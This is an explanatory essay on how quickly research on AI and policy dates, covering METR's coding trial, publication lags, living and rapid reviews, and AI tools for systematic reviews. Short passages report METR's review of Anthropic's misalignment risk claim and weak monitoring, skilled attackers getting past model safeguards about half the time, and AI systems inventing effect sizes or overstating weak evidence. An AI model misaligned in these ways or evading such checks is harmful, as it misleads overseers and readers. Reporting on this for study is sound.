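With the same computing power, researchers must do nine times as much work to make discoveries three times as fast. Cotra's range of two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

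The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that AI can make coding much faster without speeding up research nearly as much, although some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The same work then takes 5.5 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Cotra's tenfold figure requires AI to speed up everything else too, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues.

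As support, Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That figure may be too high, because developers in the 2025 trial thought a 100-minute task had taken 80 minutes when it had taken 119, so they overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff do the same, their real speed-up is about 8 times, which is still within Cotra's range. But this correction also applies a result to a new setting, where people use much better tools for different work, and nobody knows whether they make the same mistake.

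### How old the tested models are

METR posted its trial online within weeks of collecting the last data. Many researchers wait for a journal to publish their work, and by then the AI they tested may be out of date. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. For each publication, she counted the days since the release of the newest model tested.

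| Stage | Publications | Median age of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint posted online | 143 | 218 days |
| Manuscript received by a journal | 545 | 299 days |
| Journal article published online | 1,622 | 504.5 days |
| Conference paper published | 77 | 509 days |

A preprint is a paper posted before peer review, in which other researchers assess it for a journal. The difference between 218 and 504.5 days does not show that peer review adds more than nine months, because the preprints and the journal articles are mostly different papers, and Gabashvili did not match earlier and later versions of the same work. People who post preprints may choose newer models or write faster.

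The second row suggests that much of the delay comes before peer review. The models were already a median of 299 days old when the journals received the manuscripts. The median wait after that was 137 days, which includes editing, production and the time authors spent on revisions. Among the articles published after a newer version of the model was out, 81 per cent had tested a version that was already superseded when the journal received the manuscript, so even instant peer review would not have helped those authors test the latest one.

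The 299 days can also include time before the research began, if the study started with an older model, and time spent waiting for ethical approval or resubmitting after another journal rejected the paper. Gabashvili found no clear sign that more complex evaluations used older models. The median was 265.5 days for basic studies and 275 for complex ones, so careful work may not be the cause of the delay. However, she based these categories partly on abstracts, and only about a third of the journal articles gave a date of receipt. About three-quarters of the publications were on health-related topics, where approval may take longer than in computer science.

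In Gabashvili's data for 2026, 97 per cent of the publications with an identifiable successor model came out after that successor's release, so policymakers who rely on journals will usually read about models that have since been replaced. Gabashvili did not count the mistakes that reviewers caught, so her data can't show whether peer review was worth the wait.

A finding does not become wrong when the AI model it studied is replaced. In medicine, reviews lasted a median of 5.5 years before new evidence warranted an update, and nobody has published a similar figure for AI studies. METR's trial shows how quickly one result can age. The trial began in February 2025. If it had been published 505 days later, readers would have learned of the slowdown in mid-2026, about four months after METR reported that the effect had probably reversed.

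The same trial also found a gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured. This result has lasted better than the slowdown, which depended on particular AI tools that developers soon replaced. The gap depended more on people, who change more slowly. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) gave several reasons to discount a survey of the company's staff, including the small sample and METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. A funder who wants narrow research to stay useful could favour questions that depend more on people than on particular tools.

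### Whether short papers add up

Muehlhauser doubts that narrow pieces usually add up to an answer to a large question. He thinks a one-off paper or blog post of fewer than 100 pages rarely improves anyone's understanding of AI strategy, though it may help with more detailed, tactical questions. Even a good one is too short to persuade readers or support later work. He has learned more from projects that took one to five years of full-time work, such as OpenAI's papers on scaling laws.

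Muehlhauser's other example is Khan's papers on computer chips. After the fifth paper, he still couldn't tell whether they amounted to real strategic progress. By around the eighth, he could see that Khan had examined most of the important premises and most of the facts that might have defeated the argument. The case was then robust, though still uncertain.

A calculation shows why it might take that many papers. Suppose a policy is worthwhile only if eight separate premises are true, and each is 80 per cent likely before anyone studies it and 97 per cent likely after a supportive paper. With no papers, the chance that all eight are true is 17 per cent. One paper raises it to 20 per cent, five raise it to 44 per cent, and all eight raise it to 78 per cent. The eighth paper adds about 14 points, almost four times as much as the first, although each paper raises the probability of its own premise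 by the same amount.

The same calculation shows an exception to Muehlhauser's rule. A single paper that disproved one of the premises would defeat the whole case, regardless of the paper's length or date. Short papers can therefore be very useful to someone looking for a reason to abandon a plan.

A critic replied that Khan's series supports the opposite conclusion. Many of the early papers were short, and each was good enough for Khan to build on after other people had seen it. The critic thinks researchers should publish concrete pieces first and decide whether a long report is worth writing after they have heard objections and know which ideas held up. The critic also asked how Muehlhauser's view differs from saying that more research is better than less.

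Muehlhauser accepted that progress can be incremental, as Khan's was, but replied that this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers. A single author or team carries over everything they learned from the earlier papers, including what they never wrote down. This is a good reason to fund one person for two years instead of eight people for three months each, but it does not answer the critic's point that the person should publish along the way.

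Muehlhauser's "almost never" also seems too strong. Medical researchers combine short papers by different authors in every meta-analysis, because the trials measure the same thing. In AI forecasting, Crox's update of Cotra's model joined the work of four separate people or groups, and Lifland and colleagues built on METR's estimate for Anthropic. In both cases, somebody had already built a model that could take the number as an input. Muehlhauser's view is more convincing for arguments, which are harder to combine than measurements because each author may define the terms differently and rely on background knowledge that readers lack.

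Forecasters working on overall answers can help researchers who do narrow studies by publishing a model with separate inputs and saying which input affects the result most. The researchers then know what to measure next. Without that information, they may measure whatever is easiest.

### Easy questions and important ones

The choice can be sensible for each researcher and still leave the field badly balanced. Suppose an answer to one question would be worth 30 units to policymakers, but a year of research has only a 10 per cent chance of providing it. An answer to a second question is worth 5 units, and a year of research has a 90 per cent chance of providing it. A lone researcher should pick the easier question, which has an expected value of 4.5 units against 3. But once someone has spent a year on it, another year adds only 0.45 expected units, while a year on the harder question still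 adds 3, so the next researcher should take the harder one. Many won't, because nine times out of ten they would finish the year without an answer, which makes it hard to get a paper published or a grant renewed.

Measured results also attract more attention than their scope justifies. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely engineers, businesspeople and journalists share the chart of AI time horizons. The chart covers software tasks, but people often use it to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. That depends on many things the chart leaves out, such as how well AI handles work without a clear goal and whether customers will accept it, which get less attention partly because nobody has charted them.

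The most convenient measure can improve while the outcomes people care about get worse. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers showing that individual output rose with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster.

METR's work on Anthropic has a similar limit, because most of the tests behind the estimate have clear right answers. These tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

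Companies can also restrict which questions researchers can study. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could therefore publish an estimate of how fast the company's models were improving, but not of how much computing power went towards making them safer.

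## Publishing early and correcting later

Researchers who can't wait for a full study can publish a dated answer now, list the steps they skipped and revise it on a schedule. This works best for decisions that are easy to reverse, because a correction can still change them. It fails if nobody revises the answer, or if the people who relied on the first version never see the revision.

### What rapid reviewers should disclose

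Cochrane published its guidance on rapid reviews early and revised it later. According to *Lessons learnt*, an account of two rapid reviews from the COVID-19 pandemic, Cochrane issued interim guidance because reviewers urgently needed it. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024) replaced it with 24 recommendations in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance*.

Some recommendations for rapid reviews are about which shortcuts to take, and others are about what to tell readers. The 2026 tutorial by Garritty and colleagues recommends that reviewers justify every restriction in both the protocol and the report, and explain why they did a rapid review and how long it took. It suggests a table of departures from the usual methods and a log of decisions made during the review. A team that can't rate the certainty of its evidence with GRADE should say so and still comment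 on how confident it is. The people who asked for the review should agree to the shortcuts before work starts.

The *Lessons learnt* team took this advice in its reviews of travel restrictions and school measures. For each step, a table shows whether the team used Cochrane's rapid method, adapted it or followed the method of a full review.

Readers can use such a table to estimate what a review may have missed. For example, if one person screened the abstracts, the trial with volunteers suggests that this step missed about 13 per cent of the relevant studies. The effect on the conclusion is harder to estimate. King and colleagues consider disclosure critical for that reason, and suggest discussing a full review, alongside or after the rapid one, when a decision may need a definitive answer.

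### Quarantine in April and September 2020

In April 2020, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues published a Cochrane rapid review of quarantine to support the World Health Organization's advice on COVID-19. There was little research on the new disease, so they also accepted studies of two related diseases, SARS and MERS. Ryan, Mazingisa and Wiysonge (2020) explain in *Cochrane corner* that the review covered people who had been in contact with a case and people returning from countries with an outbreak. *Evidence from Cochrane systematic reviews for controlling the dissemination of COVID-19 infection* describes the 29 studies the review found, which were mostly mathematical models. The team published an update that September.

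| | April 2020 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Models of COVID-19 | 10 | 28 |
| Models of SARS, MERS and other diseases | 15 | 15 |
| Observational studies | 4 | 8 |
| All studies | 29 | 51 |
| Infections prevented by quarantining contacts, in the models | 44% to 81% | 44% to 96% |
| Deaths prevented | 31% to 63% | 31% to 76% |
| Certainty of the evidence | Low to very low | Low to very low |

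The main conclusion stayed the same. Quarantine reduces infections and deaths, and it works better when governments start early and combine it with other measures. The update added a warning that the size of the effect was uncertain.

All 22 new studies were about COVID-19, but the certainty of the evidence didn't improve, probably because 18 of them were models. A model's result depends on its assumptions, such as how many contacts stay at home, so adding models with different assumptions can widen the range of answers. In the update, the top of the range for infections rose from 81 to 96 per cent. Only studies of what happened to real people could have made the evidence much stronger, and four of the new studies were of this kind.

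The update gave governments that had introduced quarantine in April no reason to stop, and waiting for it would have delayed quarantine by five months. This is a single case, and the same team wrote both versions, so their agreement is not very surprising. Even a much longer wait would not have brought certainty. *The effects of public health and social measures (PHSM)*, a 2024 overview of 94 systematic reviews, covers quarantine and many other measures. Sixteen of the reviews used GRADE, and none found high-certainty evidence for any of the outcomes in the overview. Only five of the 94 reported social or economic effects, which a government would need to know to decide whether a measure was worthwhile.

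### When a living review is due for an update

In a living review, researchers keep looking for new studies after they publish. Cochrane recommends that they update either at fixed intervals or when new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions. In practice, teams combine these rules in different ways:

- The team behind *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* plans to search every six months, with extra updates after a major trial or a regulator's approval.
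- For *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, reviewers will check for new evidence every three months but start an update only if it is likely to make a substantial difference. Otherwise they will work on other reviews.
- The authors of *Interventions for myopia control in children* will republish only when new evidence changes a finding or their confidence in it. Once a year, they will also ask whether the review still needs to be a living one.

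Updating a review only when its conclusions change saves work, but the reviewers have to decide what counts as a change. In the invented example with four trials, the pooled odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.99. Suppose a fifth trial finds no effect, with a standard error of 0.30. The pooled odds ratio becomes 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.01. A team that looks at the size of the effect might leave the old version online, since the estimate has moved by only 4 per cent, but a team that looks at statistical significance would update it because the interval now includes 1.

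Such a rule can also leave readers unable to tell whether nothing has changed or nobody has looked. Publishing the date of the latest search would solve this, even when the conclusions stay the same. Readers also need to know when the updates will end. Under the reporting standard *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, authors should state any plan for stopping. Authors might stop because the evidence has become conclusive, the question no longer matters, no more studies are likely or the money has run out.

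### Living reviews that nobody updated

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked how often 25 such reviews had been updated by June 2023. Thirteen had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one. Authors had promised updates every four to six months for six of the reviews, but kept to that schedule for only one.

De Silva and colleagues compared the studies in 16 reviews of treatment or prevention with a list of trials kept for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. Of 241 trials that seemed to belong in the reviews, 119 were missing. Most had come out after the latest version of the review, but 49 had appeared while the review was waiting for publication.

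The median time from search to publication was 152 days, and the median gap between published versions was 410 days. The evidence in a review is oldest just before a new version replaces it:

age of the evidence = time from search to publication + time until the next version

Based on those medians, it would be 562 days old, about a year and a half. Searching more often would help only a little if each version still took five months to appear.

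De Silva and colleagues did not recalculate the results with the missing trials, so the reviews may still have been right. Most of the six review authors they interviewed thought their own reviews' conclusions were still current. But of the 12 reviews that had been updated, six were reported to have changed conclusions and two to have unchanged ones, with no information for the other four. Authors may have chosen to update reviews where they expected a change, so the share of changed conclusions is probably lower than half among the reviews that were not updated.

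The authors blamed lost funding, slow editing and their return to normal work as the emergency faded. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. A funder who wants a living review therefore has to pay for the second and third versions as well as the first, and keep editors available for them.

### Shorter updates to the International AI Safety Report

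Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the first edition came out in January 2025.

By October 2025, the leaders of the International AI Safety Report had decided that one report a year was too slow. They introduced shorter "Key Updates" because important changes could happen within months or even weeks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives reasoning models as an example. These models were new in January and nobody knew how much they would matter, but nine months later millions of people used them every day.

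The first Key Update covered what AI systems could do and what this meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year. Those figures are now far out of date. It also reported that total employment and wages had changed little. The second, published by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in November, covered safeguards. It reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time, and that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

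The teams saved time mainly by covering less. Eighteen people wrote the first Update and 13 wrote the second, while AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that over 100 experts worked on the next full report. The review process was closer to the full report's. Both Updates had the same 23 senior advisers, and a panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback.

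The writers also kept caveats close to the results. The first Update reports that the best models solved more than 60 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Soon afterwards, it warns that models may have memorised some of the problems during training, citing an analysis that found up to 35 per cent word-for-word overlap. A rapid reviewer following Cochrane's guidance would also list how the methods differed from those of the full report. The opening pages of the Updates name the people who did the checking but do not list these differences.

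The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. According to its foreword, the writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Second key update* (2025), last revised in June 2026, still listed only two Key Updates.

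The United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, also published early. It released a report marked "preliminary" on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, including economics, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Governments therefore have this broad, provisional report alongside a fairly narrow one from the other body.

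### Labels for rough work

Researchers who give overall answers can publish early too, if readers can tell how far to trust the result. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, labels some of its work accordingly. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) opens by calling itself a "rough research note", shared for feedback, and warns that its authors are "less confident in its methods and conclusions".

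The note compares how much efforts to make AI go well would achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. It estimates that, if people keep control of AI, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

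The label warns readers to be careful with the whole argument, but it doesn't show where the argument is weakest. The comparison here depends heavily on the estimate of 30 to 50 per cent. According to the paper, the main thing lowering the value of the 2027 case is the danger that a few people would gain extreme power. A reader who disagrees about that danger should change the estimate, which may also change the advice.

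Muehlhauser recommended a more detailed approach in *Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy. He advised authors to begin with a summary of their conclusions, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful reading of the studies, a quick skim, an expert's opinion or a hunch. Cotra did this when she admitted how little research she had done on algorithmic progress, but a reader who took only the median date from her report would have missed this caveat.

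### A low risk with weak support

A conclusion can be the best guess even when the support for it is weak. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk.

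An invented calculation shows how both judgements can be reasonable. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that the risk is low before you read a company's report. If the risk is low, there is a 95 per cent chance that the report will be reassuring. With weak methods, there is also a 70 per cent chance of a reassuring report when the risk is high. Reading one then raises your confidence only slightly:

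(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 92 per cent

If better methods cut the 70 per cent to 10, a reassuring report would raise your confidence that the risk is low to 99 per cent. You would call the risk "probably low" in both cases, but the chance that it is high would be more than six times as large at 70 per cent as at 10.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. A regulator can therefore see that the conclusion needs to be revisited if a new model is much more capable, even if the safeguards are unchanged, because the main reason for thinking the risk is low would no longer apply. In a living review, the conditions for an update have to be set in advance, whereas here the condition follows from METR's explanation.

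Some of the supporting evidence was also not public. Anthropic withheld examples that had led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers who judged the monitoring from the public report alone would probably have trusted it too much.

### Whether corrections reach the people who use the work

Much of the research that reaches US regulators is at an early stage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* covers 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Of their 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9 per cent) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The citations covered 921 different preprints, 401 of which later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Many of the others were recent and may still do so.

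A preprint isn't necessarily worse than a published article, and in a fast-moving field it may be the only current evidence. But a preprint can change after a comment cites it, and the comment usually stays as submitted. The study didn't check how often findings changed between the preprint and the final paper, so its figures can't show how many comments now rely on superseded results.

Companies may add to the problem when they cite their own work. Preprints made up 64 per cent of companies' citations to their own research, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The company figure comes from only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further research.

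Academics who write about AI policy also cite preprints. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, found that such citations became more common between 2015 and 2024 in the United States, Europe and South Korea. They counted any paper that cited at least one preprint, so their rates can't be compared with the 41.9 per cent. An early result can therefore reach a regulator directly, or through a peer-reviewed paper whose readers may not notice that one of its sources was provisional.

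There is little direct evidence on whether policymakers notice revisions. One review author interviewed by De Silva and colleagues said that some national policymakers did not know about the living reviews, and that people treated them as "just another study" instead of the latest evidence. Another said her team's reviews were used most in her own country, where the team had links to the national COVID-19 guidelines. These are two authors' impressions, and the researchers interviewed no policymakers. But it makes sense that an official body that regularly revises its own advice would be more likely to look for a new version.

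Authors also make corrections hard to find. Of the 20 reviews still marked as living in June 2023, 19 gave readers no way to see studies identified after publication. One author had decided no further updates were needed but could not show this in the Cochrane Library.

The digital-rights group would face a similar problem with the European Commission's questionnaire. If it submits an estimate by 15 January and finds a mistake in March, the consultation will be closed, and officials will have no particular reason to check the group's website for a correction. The group could reduce the damage by stating in its submission which finding would change its recommendation. If the Commission's own trial then produced that finding, officials would know that the advice no longer held, even if they never saw a correction.

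## Whether AI tools can make thorough reviews fast

Many living reviews go out of date because the team runs out of money or time. If AI did most of the work, researchers might no longer have to choose between a fast review and a thorough one. In several tests, AI tools have screened studies and extracted data about as accurately as people. They have done much worse at drawing overall conclusions from the studies, and some of the slowest parts of research involve little reading.

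### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

The most ambitious test used otto-SR, a system of language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reported that otto-SR redid and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, and that the same work would have taken people about 12 work-years. This probably overstates the time saved. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a similar tool, estimates that a traditional review takes about 1,100 person-hours, so 12 of them would take roughly seven work-years.

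A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* limits the claim to screening, data extraction and judging risk of bias. It compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on the first two tasks.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping relevant studies | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting irrelevant ones | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
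| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 items from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The researchers missed 18 per cent of the relevant studies, whereas pairs of online volunteers missed 2.5 per cent in the earlier screening trial. The volunteers had an easier task because they judged only abstracts, but otto-SR's lead over a good team may still be smaller than it appears in the table.

In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, though some of the extra studies may have come out after the original reviews. Two people still did part of the work by checking every discrepancy, after which two results had become statistically significant and one no longer was. The developers ran the test themselves and, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, had not released the tool as of 2026, which makes the test hard for anyone else to repeat.

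### Screening and extraction in other tests

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of data extraction in six reviews that were already under way. One group of reviewers extracted data as usual. In the other group, Anthropic's model Claude extracted the data first and a person checked it. Adjudicators assessed the results without knowing which method had produced them.

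The AI-assisted group got 91.0 per cent of the items right and the human-only group 89.0 per cent. Their major error rates were similar, at 2.5 and 2.7 per cent. AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or less than three hours for a review of four studies and 27 hours for a review of 40. A US government health agency and the research institute RTI International funded the work. The study is better evidence than the otto-SR test that AI can help an ordinary team, though the gain in accuracy is small.

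Accuracy also depends on the material. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction averaged 73 per cent accuracy, got a quarter of the cost data wrong, and was not entirely correct for any study.

Omissions were the most common mistake in both of Gartlehner's groups. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) likewise found that AI models omit key information, though what they do extract is usually right. Omissions are at least easier for a checker to spot than invented numbers, because they leave a cell empty.

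*HUMAN, AI, OR BOTH?* contradicts the otto-SR result on screening. It compared screening by two humans, by a mix of humans and AI, and by AI alone. Screening with AI was much faster but found fewer of the relevant studies.

A fast tool also has to leave a record that others can check. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewPilot*, point out that "deep research" tools, which search the web and write a report, do not record which studies they excluded. Their own system gives a reason for each screening decision and a source for each extracted value. Its accuracy is moderate, with F1 scores of at most 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction. F1 penalises both omissions and false inclusions, and a perfect score is 1.

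### What the review organisations allow

Flemyng (2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), the health-evidence organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, must keep a person overseeing the AI, and must report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement. The statement is a policy and doesn't include a test of any tool. Its authors lead the four organisations' joint group on AI methods.

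One of its suggestions is to use AI as the second screener in a rapid review. In the invented search of 2,000 records, 40 of them relevant, one person would miss about five relevant studies. If otto-SR's accuracy held and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, the two together would probably miss none. AI would also flag about 41 irrelevant papers, which would take someone up to five hours to check, while a second person would need 30 hours to screen the abstracts alone. In practice, uninformative abstracts would probably mislead both, so the pair would do somewhat worse. Second screening still looks like the best use of AI in a rapid review, because an AI mistake at this step rarely removes a study the person would have kept.

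### Two trials on policy questions

Most of these tests are about health, but the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, ran one on economic policy with two UK government departments between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). Only one could use AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude.

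| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI finished the draft 36 hours sooner but then lost almost nine of those hours to revisions. Senior reviewers found the AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive, with little to connect one study to the next. Some errors were also easy to overlook. For example, Claude reported that one study did not cover the UK, when a footnote showed that it did.

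The two reviews reached similar conclusions on two of three points, but only four of the 38 studies they cited appeared in both. Each review was done by a single researcher, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between them came from AI and how much from the people. The tools are also nearly three years old, so the 23 per cent saving is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

The UK Foreign Office funded a larger but less rigorous trial. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) had ten researchers use AI on 19 rapid reports about development and diplomacy, most of them allotted six working days. Of the researchers' comments on speed, 44 per cent were positive and 6 per cent negative. Of those on quality, 22 per cent were positive and 28 per cent negative. The researchers found AI most useful for exploring a topic and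 clarifying the question, and less useful for judging sources or writing. These findings are the researchers' opinions, and the trial had no comparison group.

Results like these become outdated quickly. Avis and colleagues describe two researchers who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT suggested did not exist, and who advised against using it for research. Two years later, the same two researchers tested a newer version and strongly recommended it.

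### Drawing the conclusion

AI may find the right studies but summarise them incorrectly. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave AI systems the questions behind 268 recent Cochrane reviews and let them search the web. A filter hid the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them. The researchers then split each answer into individual facts and compared these with the corresponding review.

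The best of the original eight systems had an F1 of 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. Without the filter, the best score was 0.508, partly because the systems could look up the answer. Depending on the system, 45 to 84 per cent of the answers contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one fact. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the systems' logs. Eighteen contained mistakes in synthesis, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing effect sizes. Only six had problems with finding or choosing sources.

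The scoring is strict, because a true statement counts against a system if the Cochrane review doesn't support it. Two doctors who checked a sample of such judgements agreed on only 69 per cent of them. But the systems often got the direction of a treatment's effect wrong, a mistake people seldom made when they took shortcuts. Missing studies usually leaves a rapid reviewer less certain, whereas an AI system may confidently report the wrong answer.

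In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had their system run an entire meta-analysis on a question relevant to AI policy, whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages do. They compared its answer with that of a published meta-analysis done by people. Both used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

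The human result was 0.020, or almost no difference. The AI result was 0.143, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.059 to 0.226. Taherinezhad and colleagues call these broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. By that standard, an effect of 0.143 would also be broadly similar to no effect. A regulator who read only the AI version would conclude that AI has a small advantage in persuasion, which the human version hardly supports.

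The AI system missed two of the seven studies in the human review. It never found one, and it couldn't get the full text of the other. It also wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred. But it added a newer study that the human team could not have used, so not every difference between the two reviews was an error.

### What stays slow

AI can suggest ways to frame a question, but someone still has to decide which outcomes matter and who will use the answer. *meta-pipe* cites a survey of 37 studies in which language models had covered 10 of the 13 steps in a review. The three missing steps were writing the protocol, rating the certainty of the evidence and interpreting the results. *meta-pipe* now automates parts of the last two, but tests of whether it can reproduce Cochrane reviews are still under way.

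Getting unpublished evidence depends on other people's cooperation. AI can write to a manufacturer for missing trial data in seconds, but the manufacturer may refuse or take months to reply. In the review of side effects described earlier, two unpublished trials carried 82.5 per cent of the weight, so faster screening would not have helped.

Judging the quality of studies is getting faster where a standard checklist exists. otto-SR's agreement with the reference judgements was 0.98 for randomised trials but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the evidence on AI policy comes from company reports, interviews and case studies, which fit such checklists less well.

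Collecting new data can take the longest. If nobody has tested whether impact assessments change what organisations do, a faster review will only let researchers learn sooner that the evidence is missing.

Cutting the labour in a review doesn't shorten the review by the same proportion. One person working full time would complete 1,100 hours in about 28 weeks, but an average review takes 67 weeks. The other 39 weeks are presumably spent on waiting, other commitments, peer review and editing. If AI removed 80 per cent of the labour and nothing else changed, the review would still take about 45 weeks.

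### When a summary repeats the AI's mistake

Fast summaries also depend on the research they summarise, which researchers increasingly write with AI. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models what happens when many papers share errors from the same AI.

The question in the model has two possible answers, and a summary reports whichever one most papers support. A share *s* of the papers take their answer from the AI. Each of the other papers is independently right with probability *q*. An AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but accepts any other paper only with probability *r*, whether or not that paper is right.

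Suppose the AI is wrong. The correct papers that get past the referee make up (1 − *s*)*qr* of all submissions. The incorrect ones consist of the AI-dependent papers, *s*, and the careful papers that happen to be wrong, (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). In a large literature, the correct papers outnumber the incorrect ones only if:

*s* < 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *r*))

If careful authors are right 80 per cent of the time and the referee accepts all dissent (*r* = 1), the threshold is 0.375. If the referee accepts half of it, the threshold falls to about 0.17.

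For example, suppose 30 of 100 papers copy the AI's wrong answer, and of the other 70, 56 are right and 14 are wrong. If the referee accepts every paper, the correct answer wins by 56 to 44. If the referee rejects half of the papers that disagree with the AI, the correct answer loses by 28 to 44, and the summary repeats the AI's error. If the referee accepts less than a quarter of the papers that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's error even when no paper has copied it.

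Kuhle's main remedy is to have summaries draw on preprints that no referee has filtered. This restores the threshold of 0.375, but enough AI-written preprints could still exceed it. Checking with a second AI would help less than it seems. Kuhle cites research on more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard.

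The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and its assumptions are severe. A good referee would accept correct dissenting papers more often than incorrect ones, and a meta-analysis weights studies by precision instead of counting votes. The thresholds therefore don't estimate when real summaries will fail. The warning about shared errors probably applies to overall answers as well. If five strategists ask the same AI for the probability of a catastrophe and adjust its number slightly, their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single opinion.

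### Whether to wait for better tools

If AI will soon make research cheaper, a funder might postpone projects that need a lot of labour and spend the money on something else in the meantime. Suppose, generously, that AI halves the labour in a project every 12 months. A project that takes 40 months today would finish soonest if the team waited about 14 months and then worked for 17, ending in month 32. But waiting leads to an earlier finish only for projects that would take more than about 17 months today. Postponing a 12-month project by a year would halve the labour to six months, but the project would finish in month 18 instead of month 12.

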